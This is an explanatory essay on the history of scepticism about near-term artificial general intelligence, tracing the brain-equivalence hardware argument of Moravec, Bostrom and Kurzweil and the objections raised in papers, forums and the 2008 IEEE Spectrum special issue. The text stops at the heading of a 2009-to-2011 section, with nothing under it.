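# Scepticism about near-term artificial general intelligence and the argument from computing power, 2007 to 2026

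## The argument from computing power, and four ways to doubt it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Nobody had built one by 2007, and people who followed the subject disagreed about whether it was a decade away, centuries away or a muddled idea. Much of the disagreement was about computers, which had become faster and cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. Hardware optimism, held by some researchers, is the view that this growth is the main thing AGI needs, so that one can estimate its date from hardware trends. AGI scepticism is the view that AGI is not near. A sceptic may still think AGI is possible, and may even work on AI. Some later forecasters ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it thinks like a person.

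The hardware trend is usually called Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) pointed out that people had since used the name loosely, for growth in either density or speed and with several different doubling times. He proposed restating the law as exponential growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Most forecasts of AGI rely on some version of that.

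The modern unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second measures speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a computation. Writers of the 1990s more often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, or teraops, trillions of operations per second. The choice of unit is a small part of the uncertainty, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ from one another by factors of a hundred or a thousand.

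### From the retina to the whole brain

The commonest form of hardware optimism is the brain-equivalence argument: AGI will arrive at about the time affordable computers match the estimated processing power of the human brain. It has three premises. The brain performs some number N of operations a second. Computers that perform N operations a second will be cheap by some year Y. The software that makes such a computer intelligent will follow soon after Y. If an affordable machine performs C operations a second today, and that number doubles every T years, then

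Y = today + T × log₂(N / C).

Y depends on the logarithm of N, so even a large error in N changes Y by relatively little. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, which moves Y by about ten years if T is one year and twenty if T is two. The formula also has no term for software.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated N from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about differences of light in one patch of the image, and the retina handles roughly ten such million-point images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The rest is multiplication:

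- One image takes a million detections at 100 instructions each, or 100 million instructions.
- Ten images a second take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions per second comes to only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He granted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and nobody yet knew how to write such programs for most of the brain.

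Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to some 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. The two figures were consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded as plausible, so the check rules out little. Moravec also compared memory. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes, or about one megabyte per MIPS, which is roughly the ratio that computers have kept throughout their history.

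The largest supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS. Moravec did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful, so he focused on when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Individual AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, between seventeen and eighteen doublings short of a brain's computing power. At 18 months per doubling, they would reach it in about 2024. Moravec himself forecast that cheap machines with the required power would appear in the 2020s.

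In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a discussion published by the same journal, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg counted connections instead, assuming 10⁸ small columns of neurons, each linked to one per cent of the others, with 100 signals a second on every link. That gives 10¹⁶ signals a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that only the finished computation matters, and that the amount of switching in a nervous system is a poor guide to it.

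Bostrom used both ways of counting as the ends of a range. The upper end, for simulating every neuron, is roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he got by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The lower end, for simulating only what neurons accomplish in groups, is Moravec's 10¹⁴.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, made the argument part of his forecast of the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people improve themselves and technology changes too fast to foresee. He expected it around 2045. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and traced that date largely to extrapolated hardware progress and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil told Forbes, in *Long Live AI*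 (2005), that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to match the brain. J. Storrs Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, thought this figure was consistent with Moravec's, since Kurzweil had a more detailed simulation in mind.

| | Operations a second | When the hardware arrives | When the software arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machines in the 2020s | At the pace of the hardware |
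| Bostrom | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputers in 2004–2008 (low figure) or 2015–2024 (high figure) | Enough neuroscience perhaps by 2012 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | Supercomputers by about 2010, personal computers by about 2020 | Models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, a machine that passes for human in conversation by the end of the decade |

### Why software was supposed to keep pace

Moravec defended the software premise mainly from the history of his own field. In computer vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. AI as a whole had seemed stuck for decades, which he attributed to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because, as prices fell, laboratories moved from multimillion-dollar machines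 to $10,000 workstations that were hardly any faster. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, and soon machines were reading print, recognising speech and driving across the country.

Moravec also explained how more computing power could replace some of the work of programming. On a 1-MIPS computer, the best programs are tuned by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program weighs so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that a learning procedure sets those numbers better than a programmer can. Character readers of the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while their successors, on machines ten times as fast, learned unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor and then copy the results into every robot. The total number of operations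 used to train a model is now called its training compute.

The economist Robin Hanson asked which computers' power was supposed to drive progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's computer, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else could greatly speed up AI, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If it was the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed evidence about those machines between 1960 and 1990, and had given none. Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because progress in those fields seemed limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where faster machines might help very little.

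Moravec answered that moving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the remaining one per cent would have given those sites a hundredfold increase in computing power, equal to about seven years of growth, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that by the same logic even the smaller field would have made a net gain. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 teraops overnight, but maintained that under current circumstances computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

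A few days later he turned the intuition into a small model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, full AI takes 10⁸ MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year, so the computers are fast enough in year 20. Firing seven eighths of the staff and spending the savings on hardware moves the date to year 17. Keeping only ten people, each with a $10 million machine, moves it to year 14. Moravec did not believe that the ten would succeed, because AI takes a great deal of trial and error and so few people could not make enough attempts. Hanson observed that the model still lacked its main part, a function relating the rate of successful trials to the number of machines and people. Without that function, the model gives only the year in which the computers are fast enough. Using it to date full AI means assuming that the necessary discoveries will have been made by then, which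 was the point in dispute.

### Sufficient, the bottleneck, or merely necessary

Hardware optimists have made claims of different strengths. The strongest is that computing power is sufficient, or so nearly sufficient that whatever else is needed hardly affects the date. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, came close to this. He estimated that existing computers were a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and thought that electronics could close the gap in a decade. He compared AI to aviation, where "with enough power anything will fly" and the design can be refined afterwards.

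Moravec was more careful in 1998. For computing to be the main bottleneck, other things must also be in short supply, but those shortages must ease faster once computers improve. This view still allows a forecast from hardware, but only while researchers, money and ideas keep coming at roughly the usual rate.

Kurzweil was confident about dates but made the weakest claim. Answering critics on the website Edge, he called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Włodzisław Duch, who worked on neural networks, had written almost the same thing in the commentary on Moravec, but as an objection. They disagreed about the software. Kurzweil proposed to take it from the brain, using scanners whose resolution was doubling every year. Duch thought neuroscientists could simulate a few neurons well or many crudely, and that the crude simulations could not do the same job.

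A condition that is necessary but not sufficient gives only an earliest date for AGI. Kurzweil's date for a human-like machine therefore depends at least as much on his forecast for neuroscience as on any forecast of computing power. Gains in programmers' productivity alone would not have been enough to meet that date. On Edge, he estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Between 2005 and 2029, those rates would multiply price-performance by almost seventeen million and software productivity by sixteen.

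### Four doubts

Some sceptics expected the growth of hardware to stop. Engineers had predicted this in the mid-1970s, when the details on chips approached 3 micrometres, and again in 1996, when they approached 0.1 micrometres and a new factory cost a billion dollars. Moravec recounted both scares and noted that progress had sped up after the first, because laboratories already had solutions that working engineers had barely noticed. These false alarms are some evidence against later ones, but they don't show how far the trend will run. Bostrom used the trend himself but thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. TOP500's *June 2006* (2006), part of a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, noted that processor frequencies seemed to be stalling. Designers could still add more processors, so this weakened forecasts of chip speed more than forecasts of computing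 per dollar.

A deeper doubt is whether more computing power is what artificial intelligence needs. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, put this doubt to Moravec within weeks of the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He also argued that a slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time. On Moravec's own estimates, a computer of the day could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single image.

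The test works well for a program that already exists. It is weaker against the argument from learning and experiment, since a researcher who waits two days for every result will try few ideas. McCarthy did allow that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase. Three decades later, his opinion had barely changed. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, and that because most researchers believed AI needed new fundamental ideas, nobody could predict its date. He was counting on what people now call algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result with less computing. Deep Blue was Moravec's best evidence, but McCarthy thought it supported his own view, because when a program needs enormous computation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand how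 to do the task efficiently. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec answered colleagues who thought the hardware was already adequate. He allowed that the idea could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

Other people expected AGI much later. Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at forecasts of a few decades and suggested a few centuries instead. One can hold this view and still accept every number in the hardware forecast. Bostrom's paper set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript, he wrote that he had never meant to deny that there was also a case against it, and that he gave superhuman AI less than an even chance of arriving by 2033.

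The remaining doubt is about the idea of general intelligence. Its extreme form rejects machine intelligence at any date. McCarthy cited the philosopher John Searle for the view that an intelligent non-biological machine is an incoherent notion, and Hubert Dreyfus for the view that AI is impossible. McCarthy rejected both views, but he also denied that intelligence is a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. He described it as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which programmers understood, so computers had some of a teenager's abilities but lacked some of a two-year-old's. If he was right, a machine could perform as many operations per second as the brain and still lack many of the mechanisms. The usual definition of AGI avoids part of this problem because it refers to work, which one can check task by task.

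### AGI soon, without the hardware curve

A person can doubt that hardware trends predict when AGI will arrive and still think it is near. Ben Goertzel (2007), who was building an AI system called Novamente, disputed Kurzweil's brain-based route to AGI. Goertzel thought that route would take until about 2040 because neuroscientists did not understand higher cognition at all. He thought ordinary computer science could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020, or in five years if his own project got enough money and everything went right. Novamente was perhaps 40 per cent complete and had three full-time staff. Another entrepreneur, Peter Voss (2006), was convinced that AGI would come in less than ten years because no fundamental technology remained to be invented. His company projected three to six years. Neither man derived his date from trends in computing power. McCarthy shared their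 belief that hardware was no obstacle, and he did not derive a date from it either.

Few outsiders shared this confidence. When researchers met at Dartmouth College in 2006 to mark fifty years of artificial intelligence research, Danny Bradbury asked in *The Independent* (*It's a no-brainer*) why nobody had yet created anything worthy of the name. In an informal poll at the meeting, recorded in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41 per cent said computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. The poll is weak evidence of expert opinion because nobody knows how many people took part, many were probably students, and some may have read "every aspect" to include consciousness.

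At the start of 2007 the fastest computer in the world was IBM's Blue Gene/L, which TOP500's *November 2006* (2006) lists at 280.6 teraflops, nearly three times Moravec's estimate for the human brain and about a thirty-fifth of Kurzweil's. Bostrom had noted in October 2005 that the machine had passed Moravec's estimate, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This was evidence against the view that computing power is sufficient by itself, but only weak evidence against Moravec, who had said that nobody would use such a machine for AI and whose forecast put a $1,000 computer matching the brain at least thirteen years away.

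## 2007 and 2008: the objections on mailing lists, blogs and Slashdot

In May 2007 someone writing as Luminal (2007) posted the brain-equivalence argument on Science Forums, a public discussion site. Luminal estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ computations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach the upper figure in under six years and a $1,000 computer to reach it in under fifteen. Luminal thought forecasts of a Singularity in the 2040s were too cautious, arguing that a single computer with the right program could start improving itself. Luminal expected that program soon, on the grounds that software that used all of a computer's power had always followed the hardware within months, or at most a few years.

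That last step is weak. Games and office programs did quickly use up the power of new processors, but Luminal's argument required programmers to know how to write a program that thinks. Another member, Sisyphus, answered that nobody understood human creativity well enough to say what a given amount of computing power would achieve. Over the next eighteen months, readers of other forums debated the same argument premise by premise.

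### How long Moore's law would last

At an Intel conference in September 2007, Gordon Moore said he expected his law to end in ten to fifteen years, though he had predicted its end before and been wrong. *End of Moore's Law in 10-15 years?* (javipas, 2007) reported the news on Slashdot, a technology site whose readers comment on one another's links. According to Fortune's *Live Moira Gunn interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum* (2007), Moore also said that barriers which looked impossible kept disappearing as engineers approached them.

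The date mattered to hardware optimists because ten to fifteen years from 2007 is 2017 to 2022, about when Moravec and Kurzweil expected cheap machines to match the brain. That period allows five to seven more doublings.

Slashdot's readers disagreed about why Moore's law had held for so long. A commenter called goombah99 said that chip makers needed customers to keep replacing their computers, so they spent just enough on research to keep the doublings coming. Another, Quadraginta, thought this was backwards. Drivers would love cars that became twice as efficient every 18 months, and farmers would love to double their output per hour of work, but neither is physically possible. Quadraginta argued that microelectronics happened to be a field where such rapid improvement was. This was the better argument, since every industry has demand for improvement but very few achieve steady doubling.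 It also implies that money alone could not prolong Moore's law past its physical limits.

Someone suggested making chips bigger, up to a cube ten centimetres on a side. A reader called Chirs worked out that such a cube would have 10,000 times the volume of an ordinary chip and draw about 300 kilowatts, or 1,250 amperes at 240 volts.

RandCraw declared Moore's law already dead. A laptop bought in 2003 ran at 2.2 gigahertz, so a new one in 2007 should have run at 8.8, but no ordinary processor reached even half that speed. Others had noted earlier in the thread that Moore's law counts transistors, which designers were now using to add processor cores. But an anonymous reader pointed out that programmers could not split most programs among many cores, and expected 16-core chips running software that used only four cores. Optimism about hardware therefore depended on both rising transistor counts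 and AI programs that could spread their work over many processors at once.

The longest of these arguments began on 3 June 2008, when jbcarr83 (2008) posted *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, which linked to a special issue of IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an international engineers' society. The post drew 483 comments. JebusIsLord reduced the case for the Singularity to the assumptions that technology would keep improving exponentially and that the brain is a deterministic computer. On these assumptions, people would eventually design a "superbrain", which would design a better one.

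A reader called fm6 attacked the first assumption, arguing that quantum tunnelling would end Moore's law within a few years. In tunnelling, electrons leak through barriers only a few atoms thick, which stops a very small switch from turning fully off. Demand would push engineers to other technologies, fm6 wrote, but progress would almost certainly be slower. In reply, fyngyrz said that valves had taken over when relays could shrink no further, followed by transistors and then integrated circuits. Chips with several layers would come next, with two layers giving one doubling and four giving another.

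That history is encouraging, but it consists of only three successions and doesn't guarantee that a fourth will come on time. Stacking also gets harder with each step, because the number of layers has to double. Ten doublings take 1,024 layers, all of which produce heat.

Surt objected that physics would never allow computers more than 10¹⁵ times faster than those of 2008. Exponential growth does have to stop somewhere, but this limit was too far away to affect anyone's forecast. A factor of 10¹⁵ is about fifty doublings, which would take a century at two years each. By Moravec's estimate, the personal computers of 1998 were fewer than eighteen doublings short of matching the brain.

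### "Smarter" and faster

The other half of fm6's objection did not depend on chips. fm6 wrote that packing in circuits does not make a machine smarter, because people did not know what "smarter" was. fm6 thought they would probably find out, but that the answer was already clearly more complicated than any technology of the next century or so. People did not know what intelligence was, as fm6 said, but the estimate of a century has no visible basis, since someone who does not know what intelligence is cannot know how long it will take to build.

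On the same day, flabdablet argued in another thread about the special issue, MetaFilter's *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), that there was no historical reason to apply Moore's law to the design side of AI. A computer performing any number of operations per second would be useless if programmers only knew how to make it run Windows Vista. Flabdablet added that simulating a brain would not avoid the problem, because nobody knew how its neurons were connected, and at the current rate of progress nobody would know by 2030.

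Even fyngyrz, who defended exponential growth, gave the sceptics some support. After forty years of programming, fyngyrz could have made a late-1970s microprocessor do things that nobody at the time knew how to make it do. This suggests that software can keep improving through knowledge as well as through faster machines, but also that the hardware was available for decades before people had the ideas needed to use it in these ways.

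A participant in the Science Forums discussion, theCPE, argued that a lack of speed was not what held AI back. A person can tell in under half a second whether a picture shows a cat. Neurons are so slow that only about a hundred can fire one after another in that time, but no computer, theCPE said, could recognise a cat in a hundred steps. Another participant traced the argument to a book by the inventor Jeff Hawkins and objected that computers' failure to do something so far did not mean they never would.

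A simpler fault is that the argument sets no limit on the total number of operations, which is what Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated. It shows that recognising a cat does not require a long chain of operations, but a hundred sequential steps can still involve an enormous amount of computing if billions of neurons work in parallel at each step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made fun of both sceptics and optimists in his November 2007 parable *Artificial Addition*. It describes people who can add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by typing in sums one at a time, and when someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the machine returns an error because nobody has supplied that sum. The leading experts expect a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old to take at least a hundred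 years. Some philosophers maintain that calculators only simulate addition, and others that Gödel's theorem rules out artificial addition. One optimist has calculated from Moore's law that calculators will be as powerful as the brain on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Other optimists want to enter more facts, let the machine read the Web, evolve it, scan a brain, or train a neural network without understanding the result.

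Anyone who has learned to carry digits can see what they all lack. Yudkowsky argued that people who are missing a basic insight will do almost anything except look for it. He also argued that nobody can tell in advance when someone will find it, so the experts' forecast of a hundred years is as baseless as the optimist's forecast of a morning in April.

The comparison works only if intelligence, like addition, has a compact underlying rule. Yudkowsky's evidence came from a neighbouring field, where logicians had struggled to express why news of a small earthquake makes a burglar a less likely cause of a ringing alarm. They kept patching their systems until Judea Pearl's graphical models, a way of calculating with linked probabilities, made the inference routine. This is a good example of one insight replacing many patches, but it does not show that one insight would be enough for general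 intelligence, which McCarthy thought was a collection of separate mechanisms. Yudkowsky's readers quickly asked whether his own approach was on the list of failed ideas, and what results it had produced.

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, wrote in 2008 in *The Singularity Is Far* that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", with room for surprises. He had worked on AI as a student and saw plenty of exciting progress, but he thought a field could be doing well without being on course to reach its final goal within anyone's lifetime. His main reason came from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly but have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for easier questions that must be answered first. He thought AI had many such questions and that most were still unanswered.

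Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He agreed that Moore's law was useless for timing AI, since the date depended on research breakthroughs. But he thought Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He argued that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, both a century before they arrived and five years before. This is a strong reply to a forecast of millennia, but it has little force against someone who says only that there is no good reason to expect AGI soon.

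Hardware matters on either man's view. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, gave "Moore's Law hence AI!" as the weakest argument on the optimists' side, because the forecasters who used it rarely explained why a computer with the brain's capacity should become intelligent. A reader asked what would have happened if computers had stayed at their 1970s level. Researchers might well have found that the best methods for human-level AI needed too much computing power even to test.

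### Machines that design better machines

In the Slashdot thread under jbcarr83's post, bunratty gave the usual argument for what would follow AGI. Human brains, which evolve very slowly, limit the rate of progress. Machines as intelligent as the best scientists could design better machines, which would design still better ones in less time, until people lived among beings that seemed like gods.

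A commenter called Goaway argued that machines could keep designing smarter successors without their intelligence growing indefinitely. In Goaway's example, people build a machine twice as intelligent as themselves. It puts all its intelligence into designing a successor, which reaches 2.5 times the human level, and that machine's successor reaches 2.75. Each gain is half the one before, so intelligence never exceeds three times the human level.

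More generally, let the human level be 1, let the first gain be g, and let every later gain be r times the one before. After n generations the level is

Iₙ = 1 + g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If r is less than 1, this approaches a ceiling of 1 + g/(1 − r). Goaway's figures, g = 1 and r = ½, give a ceiling of 3. With the same g, the ceiling is 11 if r = 0.9 and 101 if r = 0.99. If r equals 1, every generation adds the same amount and there is no ceiling. If r is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the last, which produces bunratty's runaway.

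The example proves that endless improvement does not have to lead to unlimited intelligence, so anyone who predicts a runaway has to address the size of the gains. It gives no reason to think that r is a half, which Goaway chose as an illustration. Shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do, although that total takes 12,367 generations to pass ten.

Goaway also assumed that intelligence is a single quantity that can be doubled or tripled, and that nothing else changes from one generation to the next. But the owners of such a machine could make thousands of copies of it, or run it on faster hardware. The story also begins after someone has built a machine twice as intelligent as a person, so it has no bearing on how near AGI is.

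Over on MetaFilter, delmoi made a related point about technology as a whole. The curves that people extended towards the Singularity looked exponential, but a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, would fit the same data. One common form is

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the level it approaches, k sets how fast it rises and t₀ is the date at which it is halfway up. Long before t₀ it is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)), so early measurements can't reveal how high it will go. Kid Charlemagne answered that the argument for smarter-than-human machines survives on a sigmoid if people are still on its lower part. That is correct. But the data that cannot tell the two curves apart cannot tell anyone which part of the curve they are on, either.

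### Thomas McCabe's list

The believers knew most of these objections. In January 2008, McCabe posted a set of them with rebuttals, *Singularity Objections* (McCabe, 2008), to SL4, a mailing list devoted to the Singularity. The longest entry addressed the objection that extending a graph proves nothing. McCabe agreed that the outcome was uncertain and instead described ways it could come about. Researchers could copy the brain, and projects to simulate it had already begun. What they learned about the brain might also help them become more intelligent. Or they could let a mind evolve inside a computer without understanding how it worked, as the human mind had evolved without a designer.

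This answers part of the objection by explaining how computing power could turn into intelligence. But McCabe took the computing power from the graph, expecting machines comparable to the brain to be cheap and common within a few decades, and he did not estimate how much computing it would take to evolve a mind. Readers commenting on the later LessWrong post, *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, argued over the extreme case of this idea, a program that finds intelligence by brute-force search. One thought that exponential growth must eventually make such a method work, but another replied that the search grows far too fast. To try every program m bits long, a computer must test 2ᵐ of them, so each doubling of its power lets it search programs only one bit longer in the same time. Evolution searches much less blindly, but nobody could say how much less.

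McCabe's shorter answers vary a good deal.

| Objection | McCabe's rebuttal | Does it answer the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| AI exists only in science fiction | So did rockets to the Moon, until 1969 | Yes. The objection would rule out every invention |
| People always predict big changes within their own lifetimes | The Singularity is a worthwhile goal even if it takes thousands of years | No. The objection is about dates |
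| The Singularity is the Rapture in disguise | Ordinary people would bring it about under ordinary physical laws | Yes, if the charge is belief in the supernatural. No, if the charge is wishful thinking |
| Moore's law is slowing down | Transistor counts kept to the trend into 2008, and engineers expect at least another decade | For that decade only |
| Chess programs and self-driving cars advanced slowly | Most successful AI software goes by other names | Hardly. McCabe knew of no survey that measured overall progress |
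| War or a shortage of resources could delay it | Even the Second World War did not slow technology | For war, partly. It is no evidence about resources |

The decade cited in the reply about Moore's law was less reassuring than it sounds. SYS-CON Media (2008) quoted Intel's Pat Gelsinger, who compared the law to driving on a foggy night. He said engineers had been able to see ten years ahead for the past thirty years, and he saw no end to the road. On that account, their confidence in 2008 was nothing unusual, and it covered only ten years, not the few decades that McCabe needed.

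### IEEE Spectrum's doubters

Glenn Zorpette, who edited the IEEE Spectrum special issue that set off the June threads, was a sceptic himself. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, he rejected Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive at the time would live indefinitely, "because we all know it's wrong". His better reasons were that the extrapolations were loose, the neuroscience was poor, and the predicted dates conveniently fell just in time to save the people predicting them. He thought the brain was a very powerful and odd computer, and that a machine could one day reproduce all its functions, but he objected to timetables of 25 years.

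Much of the evidence in the issue concerned consciousness and the hope of uploading one's mind to a computer. The science journalist John Horgan argued that singularity forecasts underestimated the brain's complexity, and he and the neuroscientists in the issue agreed that almost nothing was known about how brains produce consciousness. *The Singularity* (2008), a blog post that described the issue article by article, quoted Gerry Rubin, whose laboratory was mapping the fruit fly's brain. Rubin called that a 20-year problem and thought that solving it would bring researchers one fifth of the way to understanding the human mind, so at a constant pace the whole task would take a century.

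These are serious objections to Kurzweil, who proposed to take the software from the brain. They are weaker against AGI in general, because a machine could do people's intellectual work without being conscious or copying a brain. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, later set such objections aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

Alfred Nordmann (2008), a philosopher and historian of science, doubted in *Singular Simplicity* that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers, and child mortality in industrial countries had fallen by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of computing. He thought Moore's law had been a good guide to chips partly because the industry had adopted it as a plan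 and spent vast sums to keep to it. Forecasters also applied the curve to medicine and neuroscience, which had no such plan.

His best example was the brain-computer interface. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40. If that trend continued, the link would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and to remove that limit scientists would need to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. The bit rate could rise for years without anyone getting closer to that knowledge.

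When the essay attracted new readers in 2009, one of them, TomC, replied that accelerating progress was only supporting evidence for the Singularity. TomC argued that the real question was whether anyone could assemble enough processing power to produce an AI that improves itself, and that Nordmann had not discussed it. The criticism is fair. Nordmann gave good reasons to distrust growth curves borrowed from other fields, but AI was the field that could use computing power most directly.

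The magazine also questioned ten prominent technologists and thinkers. *The Singularity* reported that only three of them expected the Singularity within 70 years: John Casti, who built computer models of complex systems, and the entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman. The other seven included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Jeff Hawkins and Gordon Moore, whose law most of the forecasts relied on. Ten hand-picked people can't represent a profession, and someone can doubt the Singularity while expecting AGI. But their answers show that knowing a great deal about computers did not necessarily lead to hardware optimism.

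Nine years later, IEEE Spectrum asked another group about computers as capable as the human brain, and the respondents still disagreed. In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, Crowder (2017) noted that one expected such computers by 2029 and another in "maybe many hundred years".

The two camps did talk to each other. Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Zorpette and Horgan as speakers at a conference in San Jose that October, alongside Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner. One audience member came away convinced, and wrote in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that nobody could dismiss the idea as implausible any longer, though whether it would come true was a slightly different question.

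### Religion, and the ages of the forecasters

People on every forum compared the Singularity to a religion. On Slashdot, LS called it "nerd religion" and said AI had produced poor speech recognition and no qualitative change for a long time. JebusIsLord accepted the comparison and liked it, saying the Singularity gave unbelievers something to strive for that had a basis in fact. Aaronson also used religious language, but added that the "Rapture of the Nerds" broke no known law of physics.

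A belief can resemble a religion and still be true. The resemblance matters only if it reveals why people hold the belief, which could be checked in this case. If forecasters are hoping to escape death, they should tend to predict that artificial general intelligence will arrive while they are alive.

For a talk in 1993, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, informally looked at everyone she could find who had publicly predicted the downloading of consciousness into computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau later suspected the same pattern in predictions about other technologies.

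In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the writer Kevin Kelly defined the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who makes it. The Maes-Garreau law states that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, and half of them fell before the point if he assumed that the people who made them would live to 100. His count gave the law little support, because half is not a majority and few people live that long.

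A better test became possible when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assembled a data set of AI predictions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's institute. If people place AI near the end of their lives and expect to live to about 80, a 30-year-old will predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20. The correlation between age and predicted wait should then be close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which means that age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in the predictions. Armstrong and Sotala had analysed an earlier version of the data by a different method and also found no sign of a substantial effect.

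This is good evidence against the claim that forecasters of human-level AI time it for their own last years. Kelly's claim is looser and could still be true. If everyone, young or old, predicted AI in 25 years, the correlation would be zero, but most forecasters under 50 would still be predicting it within their lifetimes. Fear of death would not be needed to explain that. AI Impacts also points out that the motive should be strongest for technologies that might directly save the forecaster's life. Uploading is such a technology, unlike human-level AI by itself, so Maes may have been right about her colleagues.

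## 2009 to 2011: could a fast enough computer copy the brain?

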